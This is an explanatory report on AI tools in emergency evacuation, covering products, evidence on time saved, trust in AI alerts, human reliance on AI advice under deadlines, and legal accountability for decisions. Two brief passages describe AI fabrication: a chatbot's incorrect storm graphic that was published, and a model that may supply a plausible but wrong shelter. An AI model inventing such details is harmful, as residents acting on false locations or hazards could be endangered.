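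Translation needs more care, because the official on duty may not be able to read the result. *CrisiLangs* (2026) describes an alternative to machine-translating warnings. The researchers had a native speaker of each language translate and adapt example warnings, then trained one model on all five languages to write directly in each. This could produce more natural text, but a county with no Vietnamese speaker available at 3:00 a.m. still couldn't check whether the Vietnamese warning named the right road. Officials would have much less to check if they used templates that a native speaker had already approved.

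AI-invented content has already reached the public. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, reports that after Hurricane Isaias hit the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager published a chatbot's incorrect graphic of where the storm might bring a "sting jet" of high winds to the Alabama coast. The manager had wanted people in the county to take the risk seriously, and the graphic looked suitable.

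If an official asks a model for a complete evacuation order but doesn't name a shelter, the model may well supply a plausible one, such as the high school. The school may be locked, or on the wrong side of the river. Software can prevent this by filling in shelters, roads and times only from the county's records and leaving a visible gap when a record is missing.

### What is on the market, and who uses it

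RAND's researchers collected their data between October 2025 and March 2026. The 1,179 products they found came from 717 companies. About 53% are for responding to disasters, 36% for recovery and 12% for preparedness, with some products in more than one group. More than 40% are general business tools not designed for emergencies. Most products do only part of a job, so a county that wanted zones, traffic estimates, summaries and alerts might have to buy several.

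Small agencies would find these tools difficult to adopt. Jensen and colleagues found that 62% of products need technical work to connect them to existing systems, and about one in five works only as an add-on to another product. About 68% of the companies don't advertise round-the-clock technical help. The researchers gave up on reporting prices because they were so hard to find.

Dependence on the internet may be the products' most serious weakness. About 78% need a continuous connection, and only 10% work fully offline. Storms and fires bring down power lines and phone masts, so a county could lose its evacuation software during an emergency. A printed zone map and a list of pre-written messages would be a cheap backup.

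The survey describes products on the market, based almost entirely on public information, much of it from the companies themselves. The researchers also used language models to search for products, a method that favoured companies that advertise their AI well. They didn't rank the products or test their performance, so the survey can't show whether any of them gets an evacuation order out sooner.

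Adoption is at an early stage, mostly in larger and richer places. Only 3% of state emergency offices provide AI to local or tribal offices, the lowest rate for any technology in the Argonne survey that Jensen and colleagues cite. Informal use seems to have grown faster than purchasing. Participants in Aspen Digital's workshops most often mentioned using language models for tasks such as research, notes, translation and incident plans. Some had an approved model, while others said they or their staff used personal accounts and entered only public information.

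Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies don't allow staff to use generative AI, but that experts think its use is already widespread. A county may therefore be sending the public AI-written text without having bought an AI product or set rules for checking it.

### The evidence on time saved

The largest claim comes from Genasys, whose software Los Angeles County was using. *Genasys Inc*, a company profile on the website of the mapping firm Esri, states that Genasys's zone software cuts the time from recognising an incident to notifying the community by 90%. The profile gives no method, number of incidents or basis for comparison. A 90% cut from an hour would leave six minutes, which is believable for a trained team replacing an awkward paper system in a simple fire, but less believable as a general rule.

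Other statements are vaguer, and they are a sales message, an expectation and an impression rather than measurements. Genasys' *Evacuation Management Best Practices* promises to reduce response time "from hours to minutes". When Yolo County announced that it had adopted the software, it told residents that the software would "significantly reduce" the time to notify them. The fire chief who brought Genasys to the Texas group told Firehouse that it lets him start notifications "within minutes".

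The closest thing to an outside evaluation is an interview study by Oregon State University's Policy Analysis Laboratory with the Oregon Fire Chiefs Association. Crocker writes in *Enhancing Public Safety*, a post on Genasys's own blog, that the researchers interviewed fire and police professionals in California and Oregon who had used the software in wildfires over the previous five years. Experienced users can explain where a tool helped or got in the way, but interviews can't show how many minutes it saved, because nobody timed the same evacuation without it.

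The evacuation order for West Altadena provides a rough check on the 90% figure. The county had the zone software that night, and the order still went out 67 minutes after the radio report that the fire was moving west. If the software had cut the time by 90%, the order would have taken 670 minutes, or more than 11 hours, without it, which is hard to believe.

The process was not quick even with the software, although the software may have saved some time. One night with newly trained staff is not enough to disprove an average. Los Angeles County's summary of the McChrystal Group review found a clear gap in the switch from the old alert system to the new one, but added that it "did not appear to cause significant issues".

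Software can also create work. On January 9, 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for part of the San Fernando Valley, near the Kenneth fire. It reached phones across the county of 10 million people. An inquiry by Representative Robert Garcia found that county staff had set the target area correctly, but it was not saved to the federal alert system, possibly because of a network disruption (Insurance Journal, 2025). The county told Garcia that it immediately cancelled the message and sent a clarification.

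Genasys replied that the inquiry had overlooked "dramatic improvements" in how quickly its software got evacuation notices out. The McChrystal Group's review might have tested that claim and the explanation for the error, but it covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* says Garcia's report had suggested the reviewers look further into the company's account. Nothing in these sources suggests that AI caused the error, and an AI tool that chose the right zones in seconds would have depended on the same connection.

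A county could get better evidence from a one-day exercise. Two similar teams would work through the same simulated flood, one with the software and the other with a paper map and templates, then swap methods for a second flood. An observer would record when each team recognised the danger, chose the area to evacuate, approved the order and sent it, and whether the team picked the right streets. Each step should be timed separately, because software that halves the time for drawing zones won't help much if most of the delay comes from finding someone to approve the order.

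### How the public responds to AI alerts

People seem to trust disaster warnings from a government more than those from an AI. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports this result from two online experiments with 599 residents of China. When the government and the AI agreed, participants' trust and their intention to protect themselves both rose. When the two conflicted, participants tended to follow the higher-level warning, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it.

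These results apply best to an app that issues warnings in its own name, such as a flood website that shows danger before the county has acted. They apply less well to an alert that a language model drafted and a sheriff sent, because the resident sees the sheriff's name. The experiments also measured what people intended to do while they were safe at a computer, and trust in government may work differently in Texas.

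Trust varies within a single city, too. Researchers in Austin surveyed speakers of Spanish, Vietnamese, Arabic, Chinese and Korean about weather emergencies, government and AI-generated messages. Atkinson, one of the researchers, said that trust in AI "is not uniform across populations" (Texas Connect, 2025). The team struggled to recruit participants, and city officials told them that some communities trusted institutions less. The people who declined may be those who trust official messages least, so the survey could overstate how acceptable AI alerts are.

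Walling, Desens, O'Neill and their co-authors (2026) avoided having to recruit people by testing evacuation messages on a simulated population. Messages that both raised fear and assured people they could protect themselves persuaded the most simulated residents to leave. Adding that other people were leaving did not clearly persuade more. An agency could use this method to discard weak drafts cheaply, but simulated residents respond according to the model that generates them, so the results are poor evidence of what real families would do.

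Much less is known about how people react when an AI alert is wrong. Researchers have designed an experiment in which 420 people would see a hurricane alert from an AI or a human, with either the correct shelter address or a wrong one that locals would recognise. They expected people to judge the AI's mistake more harshly than a human's, but as of 2025 they had published only the design and this prediction, not results.

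## Do people decide better or worse with AI advice under time pressure?

In several experiments, people decided somewhat more accurately with AI advice than without it, even with only seconds to answer. Wrong advice also led some of them to abandon a correct answer. Nobody appears to have measured either effect in working officials deciding whether to order an evacuation. Most of the evidence comes from doctors, paid volunteers and people playing a game.

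### How to measure whether advice helps

Researchers usually compare people's accuracy and speed with and without the AI. They also look for overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn against asking people how much they trust a tool instead, because someone can trust a tool a great deal and still follow it when they shouldn't.

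A tool's accuracy alone is not enough to show whether it improves people's decisions. Suppose the Texas county judge works through 100 simulated flood nights without advice, then 100 similar nights with a tool that gives the right advice on 80 of them.

| | Nights | Judge right without advice | Judge right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's advice is right | 80 | 58 | 72 |
| Tool's advice is wrong | 20 | 12 | 6 |
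| All nights | 100 | 70 | 78 |

The advice raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 78%. But on the 20 nights when the tool is wrong, the judge makes 14 mistakes instead of 8.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) measures overreliance as the share of wrong human decisions among cases where the AI is wrong. Here that is 14 out of 20, or 70%. Underreliance is the share of wrong human decisions among cases where the AI is right, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. The 70% figure overstates the tool's harm, because the judge would have been wrong on 40% of those nights without the tool.

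Whether this trade is worth making depends on which mistakes the advice removes and which it adds. In the earlier example, a needless evacuation of the riverside streets cost $150,000, and missing a deep, fast flood cost $30 million. Correcting 14 false alarms would save $2.1 million, but if one of the six new mistakes is missing such a flood, that mistake costs about 14 times as much. Conversely, a tool that catches one such flood the judge would have missed saves as much as 200 false alarms cost.

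Speed also matters in the same example, because every minute of delay after 2:20 a.m. left five more people on the streets when the water arrived. A tool that helps the judge reach the right decision ten minutes sooner gets another 50 people out.

### What the disaster studies measured

The best evidence that AI can improve decisions in a disaster comes from a wildfire game. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds in total. Players saw a map of healthy, burning and burnt squares and chose which burning square to deal with next. An AI ranked the options and greyed out the weaker ones, and players had to choose from the rest. Players with this help scored about 30% higher than people playing without it, and over 2% higher than the AI playing alone.

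Players with AI advice beat the AI, which was already far better than the unaided players. If they had accepted its top choice every time, they would only have matched it, so they added a little judgement of their own. They could not reject the advice altogether, but a county judge has to be able to. A tool that hid the option to wait would take away part of a decision that the law gives to the judge.

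Other disaster studies reported promising results but did not test whether officials decide better with AI advice. In *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management*, Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 rescue or relief workers, 30 volunteers and 19 disaster victims to assess social media posts, satellite images and drone images. These 61 people judged, for example, whether a post was informative or a building was damaged. The AI was right 88% of the time and the rescue and relief workers 65%.

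None of the participants saw the AI's answers, so the experiment measures how much advice could help, but not whether people would take good advice or spot bad advice. The AI also had an advantage because the researchers had trained it on the same collections of labelled posts and images that they used to mark the answers. One of its components recognised only 47% of the drone images labelled as showing destroyed buildings, so an official who relied on it to find the worst damage would have missed more than half.

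The largest reported effect is for Climate RADAR, a system that uses a language model to turn warnings into personal instructions. In *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience*, Lim (2026) evaluated it on flash floods and heatwaves through simulations, a study with 52 participants and a pilot in one city. The share of people who took the recommended protective action rose from 41.9% to 79.4%, and typical response time fell from 20.3 minutes to 11.7.

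These figures describe how people responded to alerts, not how officials decided whether to send them. City staff took part in interviews and gave the system an average trust rating of 4.4 out of 5, but that is little evidence of how good their decisions were. The pilot reported 26% fewer cases of several volunteer teams going to the same place, so the system may have helped staff coordinate.

Even as evidence about the public, the comparison is hard to interpret. Accounts differ on what the people without Climate RADAR had. In one, they received a text such as "Flood risk in your area", which doesn't tell anyone what to do, and in another they used dashboards. A well-written alert from a person might have closed much of the gap between the groups. Older people and migrants gained less from Climate RADAR than other participants, partly because they found the terms unfamiliar or could not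 work out where the shelters were.

An experiment by Zhong and Xu, published in *Risk Analysis*, tested how 322 Chinese emergency officials responded to AI recommendations that varied in how closely the reasoning matched the officials' own and how much empathy the AI expressed. Officials were much more likely to adopt a recommendation when its reasoning matched theirs. Empathy had a weaker effect.

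Zhong and Xu measured whether officials adopted the advice, not whether they were right to do so. Familiar reasoning could help an official recognise good advice, but it could also make bad advice easier to accept. For example, a tool might recommend waiting because the river usually takes four hours to reach the streets. That reasoning is correct for most nights and would sound right to anyone who knows the river, even on a night when the water will take only two hours.

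In *Human-AI Use Patterns for Decision-Making in Disaster Scenarios*, Domfeh and Dancy (2025) reviewed 51 studies and concluded that AI may help people understand disasters and respond more efficiently. But several of the results they describe are about software, such as a system that classified disaster videos with up to 73% accuracy, or a language model that produced response plans within seconds. Someone still has to read those plans and decide whether they are good. Domfeh and Dancy call for researchers to evaluate these systems in real conditions.

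### Pathologists with ten seconds to answer

Medicine has better experiments, because researchers can give experts cases with known answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the same images after a two-week break with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

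The AI made realistic mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and had substantial errors on the rest.

| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers that became wrong after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
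| Average error in those answers | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average and seems to have offset most of the harm from the countdown. Experts who had the AI and a ten-second countdown did better than experts who had neither. The experts always worked without the AI first, so practice may explain a little of the improvement.

The weight measures how far someone moves from their own estimate towards the advice, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it fully. If the county judge thinks there is a 20% chance of flooding and the tool shows 60%, a weight of 0.48 moves the judge's estimate to about 39%, and a weight of 0.54 moves it to about 42%. The countdown therefore had a real but small effect on how much the experts relied on the AI.

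Averaging two independent estimates is often sensible, so giving the advice about half the weight isn't a mistake in itself. The problem was that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was poor, although by less. Psychologists call this anchoring. Seeing a number shifts people's own estimates towards it, even if they have reason to doubt it.

The countdown did not make experts abandon right answers more often, but when they did, their final answers were further from the truth than without the countdown. That finding is based on only 19 answers in each condition, so it is much less certain than the overall gain in accuracy.

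Another result from Rosbach and colleagues matters more for evacuations. They counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a certain genetic test. Experts switched sides to agree with the AI in 67 cases, going from wrong to right in 29 and from right to wrong in 38.

The AI brought the experts' percentages closer to the truth on average, but more of these switches did harm than good. An evacuation trigger is a similar threshold. A tool could improve a county judge's estimates over a season and still push the estimate to the wrong side of the trigger on the night the judge has to decide. A vendor that reports only the average error would not reveal this.

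### Trauma teams who decided before the advice arrived

Emergency medicine is closer to an evacuation because the information arrives piece by piece. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 trauma clinicians 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. The clinicians heard a report of about 90 seconds, then had 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

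Participants had no AI support for some cases. For others, they saw either a summary that filled in as the report went on, or the same summary followed by a recommendation at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support, and the clinicians took no longer. Accuracy rose from about 56% to between 64% and 68%. The summary alone did not produce a clear improvement, but the difference between the two kinds of support was not clear either, so a county can't conclude from this experiment that support helps only when it includes a recommendation.

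Underreliance was the more common problem. The clinicians got 69 of 203 decisions wrong with a correct recommendation on the screen. In 51 of the 69, they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared and did not correct it. They saw 71 wrong recommendations and switched from a right answer to a wrong one only twice. In about a third of all cases with a recommendation, they had finished before it appeared.

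It is unclear how much of the improvement came from following the advice, because the clinicians were about as accurate when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right. Some said that disagreeing with a recommendation made them stop and reconsider. That could help even if the advice was wrong, but only if they had time.

#### Why a deadline can increase or reduce reliance

The pathologists relied more on the AI when they were short of time, while many trauma clinicians barely used it. Earlier experiments conflict in the same way, and differences in the order of events probably explain much of the disagreement.

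Domfeh and Dancy describe an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which people saw an AI's prediction at the start. When the prediction was wrong, people disagreed with it 48% of the time if they had 10 seconds and 67% if they had 25. Mastrianni and colleagues review an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. People with less time were less likely to change their minds and accept it.

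In both experiments, people in a hurry stayed closer to the first information they received. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate while studying each image, whereas the trauma clinicians had heard most of the case before they got the AI's advice. Mastrianni and colleagues describe a third experiment in which, under time pressure, people who saw the advice first answered faster than those who saw it later, and about as accurately. The participants in these three experiments were not experts in the tasks, which included predicting students' grades and choosing medicines.

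An AI recommendation could strongly influence a county judge if it arrives in the first message of the night, but it might have little effect an hour later, when the judge has already told the coordinator to wait. Whether officials should therefore make their own judgement before seeing the advice depends on how much time they have.

### Higher stakes and deference to wrong advice

People may not check advice more carefully when lives are at stake. Johnson tested something close to this with 52 online participants, who diagnosed an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone and then again with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them.

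In a study of diagnosis, some participants read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus for accuracy, while others read that it was life-threatening and had a £4.50 bonus at risk. With AI advice, the higher-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis than the lower-stakes group but was no more accurate, and it was wrong more often when the AI was wrong.

When participants were right at first and the AI then gave a wrong answer, the typical participant in the higher-stakes group kept the right answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the lower-stakes group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who thought for longer were more likely to keep a right answer when the stakes were low, but not when they were high.

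Johnson's participants had no deadline and stood to lose only a few pounds, whereas a wrong evacuation decision can kill people the official knows. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to assume that worried officials will be careful. Someone who can't tell whether their own judgement is sound may think for ten minutes and still defer to the software. They may also hope to be blamed less if they follow its advice, which raises the question of who feels responsible for the decision.

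### When advice should help and when it should harm

Advice is most likely to help when the tool detects something the official has not had time to notice. In west Altadena, a message at 1:00 a.m. linking the scattered reports of fires west of Lake Avenue would have given the commanders new information, which they could have checked by radio in a minute. Even if the software had got one address wrong, they could easily have found the mistake.

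AI advice is most likely to do harm when the official cannot check it and the tool lacks the same information everyone else lacks. The South Fork near Camp Mystic, for example, had no gauge. A tool could still have shown a probability of flooding there, but a precise figure would have hidden how little anyone knew.

Suppose a county judge hears from a deputy that a creek is rising fast and estimates a 25% chance of a moderate flood. The threshold for ordering an evacuation is 15%, so the judge should act. Then the judge sees the tool's estimate of 2%, which is based on hour-old gauge data. If the judge gives the tool a weight of 0.54, as the hurried pathologists did, the combined estimate falls to about 13% and the judge waits. The tool's advice has reversed the decision even though the judge gave it only about half the weight.

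An official can also miss a danger because the tool did not flag it. Researchers distinguish this error from acting on a wrong recommendation, which is mainly what the pathology, trauma and block-creature experiments tested. A flood tool would raise no alarm on most nights, and an official who has got used to that may stop checking the river.

The effect of AI advice also depends on how skilled the person is compared with the tool. If a tool is right on 95 nights out of 100 and the county judge alone is right on 70, a judge who often overrides it will usually make things worse. As AI forecasts improve, relying on them too little will do more harm. Such underreliance may already be common. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study based on workshops with American emergency managers, reports that most practitioners remain cautious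 about AI, partly because they cannot see how it reaches its answers.

Showing the reasons for a recommendation, an obvious remedy to try for both problems, can backfire. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on an AI mostly when it was wrong.

### How far the results carry to an evacuation

Officials probably over-rely on AI more than participants in the experiments did, because they rarely order evacuations. The pathologists estimated tumour cells as part of their job, and those with more experience relied less on the AI. A county judge may order only one evacuation in a term of office. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices. This is normally a weakness, but a novice may be a fairer comparison for a newly elected county judge than an experienced pathologist is.

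Participants in the experiments also had many chances to become wary of the AI, because it was wrong in at least a quarter of the cases. If a river floods on one night in 100, however, a tool that never gives a warning is right on 99% of nights. An official could use it for months and first see it fail during the worst flood in years.

Officials learn slowly from experience with these tools because feedback is delayed and can be misleading. Johnson's participants practised with the correct diagnoses on the screen, whereas an official may wait months for a review of what happened. Suppose the tool wrongly recommends waiting when there is a 30% chance of a deadly flood. Seven times out of ten, no such flood occurs, and the official concludes that the advice was good.

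The experiments mostly tested one person at a screen, whereas an evacuation usually involves several people in different places. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), based on interviews with 25 emergency medical clinicians, describes how information gets worse as it passes between people and agencies. In the Texas case, the emergency manager might see a 40% chance of flooding, with a wide uncertainty range and an old gauge reading, while the county judge may hear over the phone only that the software's advice is to wait.

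A second person can also catch a mistake, but only by checking information from outside the tool. For example, a coordinator can give the judge new evidence by phoning a deputy at the bridge, but not by reading out the same screen. Disagreeing with the tool may be harder in a group. Some of the trauma clinicians worried that colleagues would distrust them if they went against a recommendation.

Failing to evacuate before a flood can do so much more harm than evacuating unnecessarily that the usual definition of good reliance can be wrong for evacuations. Most of these experiments count a missed case and a false alarm as one mistake each. Suppose floods follow 5% of a tool's recommendations to wait. By the usual measure, an official who overrides all of them relies far too little on the tool, because it is right 95% of the time. But if those floods would be deep and fast, a 5% chance is ten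 times the threshold for ordering an evacuation. The official is right to override these recommendations every time, unless the tool can distinguish dangerous nights from safe ones much more reliably.

Officials may favor evacuation without doing the calculation. If they respond to conflicting warnings as the public did in the Chinese experiments, they will accept wrong advice to evacuate more readily than wrong advice to wait. This would protect people in a deadly flood but cause needless evacuations in a shallow one.

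### What remains untested on emergency managers

None of these experiments gave working emergency managers a mix of right and wrong AI advice about an evacuation under a realistic deadline and measured what they did. Researchers therefore do not know whether such advice would make their orders earlier or more accurate, or how often the managers would notice its errors. Researchers also have not measured what happens when the tool fails to raise an alarm, when one official describes its output to another by phone, or when the person deciding has just woken up.

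The time limits are another gap in the evidence, because ten seconds is far shorter than officials have for almost any evacuation decision, and the trauma cases lasted about two minutes. An official with half an hour has time to phone someone at the river, and making that call should reduce anchoring.

Researchers could test how AI advice affects evacuation decisions by repeating the Ohio State University hurricane simulation with several storms and floods, and randomly assigning some officials to receive AI recommendations, a few of them wrong. They would need to record when each official acted and which areas the order covered, and count missed floods and false alarms separately.

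Such an experiment would need many participants to detect a small effect. If wrong advice raised the share of bad decisions from 40% to 70%, as in the example of the 100 simulated nights, a study with about 40 officials in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 47%, the researchers would need nearly 800 officials in each group, or would have to ask each official to judge many more cases.

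## Who answers for an evacuation decision made with an AI tool?

A county judge who follows an AI tool's advice still answers for the decision, because the law gives the judge, not the software, the power to order an evacuation. Answering for it may mean legal liability, where a court can punish the person or make them pay compensation; political answerability, where voters, legislators or a superior can demand an explanation and remove them; or moral responsibility, which depends on whether they deserve blame. The three-part test for accountability applies differently to each.

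| | Authority and a real chance to decide | Reasons | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Did the law give this person a duty to act? | Was the conduct negligent or reckless, or did it break a fixed rule? | Damages or a criminal sentence, unless immunity applies |
| Political answerability | Did the public expect this person to take charge? | Does the explanation satisfy voters, legislators or an inquiry? | Loss of an election or a job |
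| Moral responsibility | Did the person understand the danger, and could they have changed the outcome? | Were the reasons good, given what the person knew? | Deserved blame |

### Immunity in the United States

American officials seldom pay damages for an evacuation decision. Lawmakers and courts grant them immunity partly because officials who feared being sued for every hard choice might choose whatever was safest for themselves.

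The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but not over a "discretionary function". Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), this exception applies if the employee had a choice and it was the kind of choice that involves policy, such as weighing safety against cost. Deciding whether a 40% chance of flooding justifies waking 600 people seems to meet both conditions.

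State law governs suits against the county judge. California's Emergency Services Act protects state and local agencies from liability for their employees' discretionary decisions in an emergency, including decisions not to act. Texas counties are immune by default, and the Texas Tort Claims Act lifts that immunity mainly for injuries involving vehicles, premises or tangible property. A late evacuation order fits none of these categories, and a wrong number on a screen probably doesn't either, since the Texas Supreme Court has held that information is not tangible property. If a family sues the judge personally, the judge has a defence for discretionary acts done in good faith and within the judge's authority.

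A fixed trigger can weaken this kind of protection. Suppose a county's plan says that the judge "must" order an evacuation when the tool shows a 15% chance of a moderate flood. A judge who is still waiting at 20% has broken that rule, and a family's lawyer could argue that the decision was no longer discretionary. In Texas the suit would probably fail anyway, because the county has broad immunity. Elsewhere, a cautious county lawyer may prefer "should consider", which protects the county better but gives the judge more room to delay the order.

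Families of girls who died at Camp Mystic sued the camp and its owners in November 2025, alleging gross negligence. A private camp has no governmental immunity, so those suits won't settle whether a Texas official can be liable for a late order. Officials are more likely to answer for one in an election, or in an outside review like those that followed the Eaton fire, than in court.

### The criminal investigation in Valencia

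Spain has taken a much harsher approach. On October 29, 2024, floods killed more than 230 people in the Valencia region. The regional government sent its first phone alert at 8:11 p.m., when people were already dying. A judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, has since been investigating whether the delay amounted to negligent manslaughter and injury. News reports of the case don't mention an AI tool, but the officials' defences resemble those an official using one might offer.

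The two suspects are Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, her deputy for emergencies. According to Reuters, the judge who placed Pradas under investigation said the problem "doesn't lie in the absence of information" but in officials ignoring it, failing to understand it or failing to act on it.

According to Diari Valencia's *Catarroja Judge Upholds Handwriting Test for Salomé Pradas in DANA Management Case* ("dana" is the Spanish name for this type of storm), the judge found that the alert system was working and that a technician needed only 2 minutes 35 seconds to validate the message. The judge considered that an alert at 5:20 p.m. telling people to move to higher floors would have been fully effective. The real alert went out 171 minutes later. Officials spent some of the delay consulting lawyers and drafting the text in Valencian, the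 regional language. A language model might have shortened the drafting, but the judge's main complaint is that the people with the power to decide did not use that power.

Orain's *Negligence in DANA management?* (2025) reports that Pradas cited inexperience and passed responsibility to the technicians, while Argüeso claimed not to have known what was happening. The judge called their ignorance of the alert system "hardly justifiable", in a ruling quoted in Ara's *The DANA judge accuses Pradas and Argüeso of "botched negligence"*. An official who told this judge "I relied on the software" would probably have to explain why they did not understand what the software could and couldn't do.

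The case also includes a dispute over what counts as advice. That afternoon José Manuel Cuenca, the regional president's chief of staff, messaged Pradas, "No lockdown, Salo." Cuenca describes such messages as opinion or advice. The judge treats them as orders because of Cuenca's position, according to Ara's *The judge in the DANA case requests that Carlos Mazón be charged*. Software has no rank, so officials can refuse its recommendation more easily, unless a superior has told them to follow it.

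The president, Carlos Mazón, spent much of the afternoon at a restaurant. In February 2026 the judge asked the Valencian High Court to investigate him for "negligent inaction", and in March the court unanimously refused. Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón* explains the reasoning. A person can commit manslaughter by failing to act only if they have a specific legal duty to protect the victims, which Spanish lawyers call the position of guarantor. Regional law gave sole command to Pradas. Mazón would have acquired the duty only by declaring a catastrophic emergency, which he never did.

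Mazón had already resigned in November 2025 under pressure from across the political spectrum (Oelofse, 2026, *Court rejects move to indict Valencia leader over floods*). The public had expected the president to take charge even though the law did not require it. After the ruling, the Socialist party insisted that Mazón still had to account for what happened, according to El Cronista.

Nobody has yet stood trial. The judge has extended the investigation to April 2027 (Barrionuevo, 2026, *La jueza alarga hasta abril de 2027 la causa de la DANA*). In October 2026 the judge wrote of "clear signs" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, a district of Valencia city, and criticised the wording of the alert and the officials' ignorance of their own powers (RTVE, 2026, *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"*). The next month the judge ruled out speculative investigations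 of local mayors, who also had no guarantor duty (Marco, 2026, *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida*). The judge is also examining six more deaths, which would bring the death toll to 240 (À Punt, 2026, *La jutgessa de la dana estudia sis casos de noves possibles víctimes*).

If Spanish courts apply the same reasoning to a decision made with AI, criminal liability will fall mainly on whoever was in command at the time. The person who chose the software or set its threshold would rarely have a specific duty to protect the victims. This keeps a named person responsible, but it may be the wrong person if the tool was the main cause of the error.

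### Who deserves blame when the software is wrong?

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in the use of learning machines. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine if that person can predict and control what it does. A learning system's behaviour depends on its data as well as its makers' instructions, so both the maker and the operator may be unable to predict a particular output. Matthias concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for such an output. Dcruz and colleagues apply the argument to disaster management, writing that it would be unreasonable to hold officials or manufacturers fully accountable for errors that neither could anticipate.

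The argument is stronger for a system that acts alone than for one that advises a county judge. It also fails to distinguish predicting a particular failure from predicting how often forecasts are wrong. Nobody may be able to predict that a river model will fail on a certain Friday, but a county can find out beforehand that floods happen 25% of the time when the model gives a 10% chance. Relying on those forecasts without asking about their record is an ordinary human mistake. If the county did ask, and the judge sensibly held off on evacuating because a reliable forecast gave a 0.2% chance of a deadly flood, nobody may deserve blame for the deaths. The same is true of many decisions based on human forecasts, though the families are still owed an explanation.

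The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite injustice, in which the wrong person is blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers, despite having had little control over what the system did. One of the paper's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a confusing situation. A county judge who wakes to a recommendation at 2:55 a.m., with the alert due out by 3:00, is in a similar position.

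Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) found in *From Tool to Agent* that workers can still answer for results after authority has moved to an AI, a mismatch they call "accountability-authority asymmetry". They interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management, none of whom worked in disaster management. Doctors could weigh an AI's suggestion and make the final call, but bank staff had to explain loan refusals that the software had decided. In management jobs, a recommendation could become the expected course of action even without a formal rule. A county judge starts out like the doctors. If colleagues come to treat the tool's recommendation as the default, the judge keeps the legal authority to decide otherwise but may find it hard to use.

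The main reply to both Matthias and Elish is that the agency and its leaders remain responsible, because they chose the tool and decided how staff would use it. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, made a strong version of this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green argued that people often can't do the checking that oversight policies assign to them, and that a nominal human check can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Green proposed that agencies justify an algorithm, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works, before adopting it.

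This reply seems right for most errors that come from the tool itself, because leaders have months to test a product and the judge has only minutes. But many people share the earlier decision. An emergency manager recommends the product, a purchasing office checks the price, elected commissioners approve the money, and a vendor's engineer sets the threshold. Each can blame the others, and some may have left by the time a flood comes. The reply works only if one of them is on record as responsible for the choice.

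### The "Don't blame me" experiment

Feeling responsible is different from being responsible, but it can affect how carefully people decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't blame me* with 274 online participants who oversaw a simulated delivery drone.

Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. In each video an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather, and ten seconds later the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group could choose any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe and left four, two or one available.

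The AI never removed the correct action in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced a failure. They then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | One action left | Two, four or six actions left |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility for the crash | Lower | Higher, with no clear difference between the three groups |
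| Sense of having caused or been able to prevent it | Weaker | Stronger |
| Correct decisions in the first nine rounds | More | Fewer, with no clear difference between the three groups |
| Time taken to decide | Shorter | Longer |

People felt as responsible with two options as with six, but narrowing the choice to four or two did not make them more accurate. Accuracy improved only when the AI left a single action, which was always the right one, so the human added nothing. Faas and colleagues point out that this raises the question of why a human should be involved.

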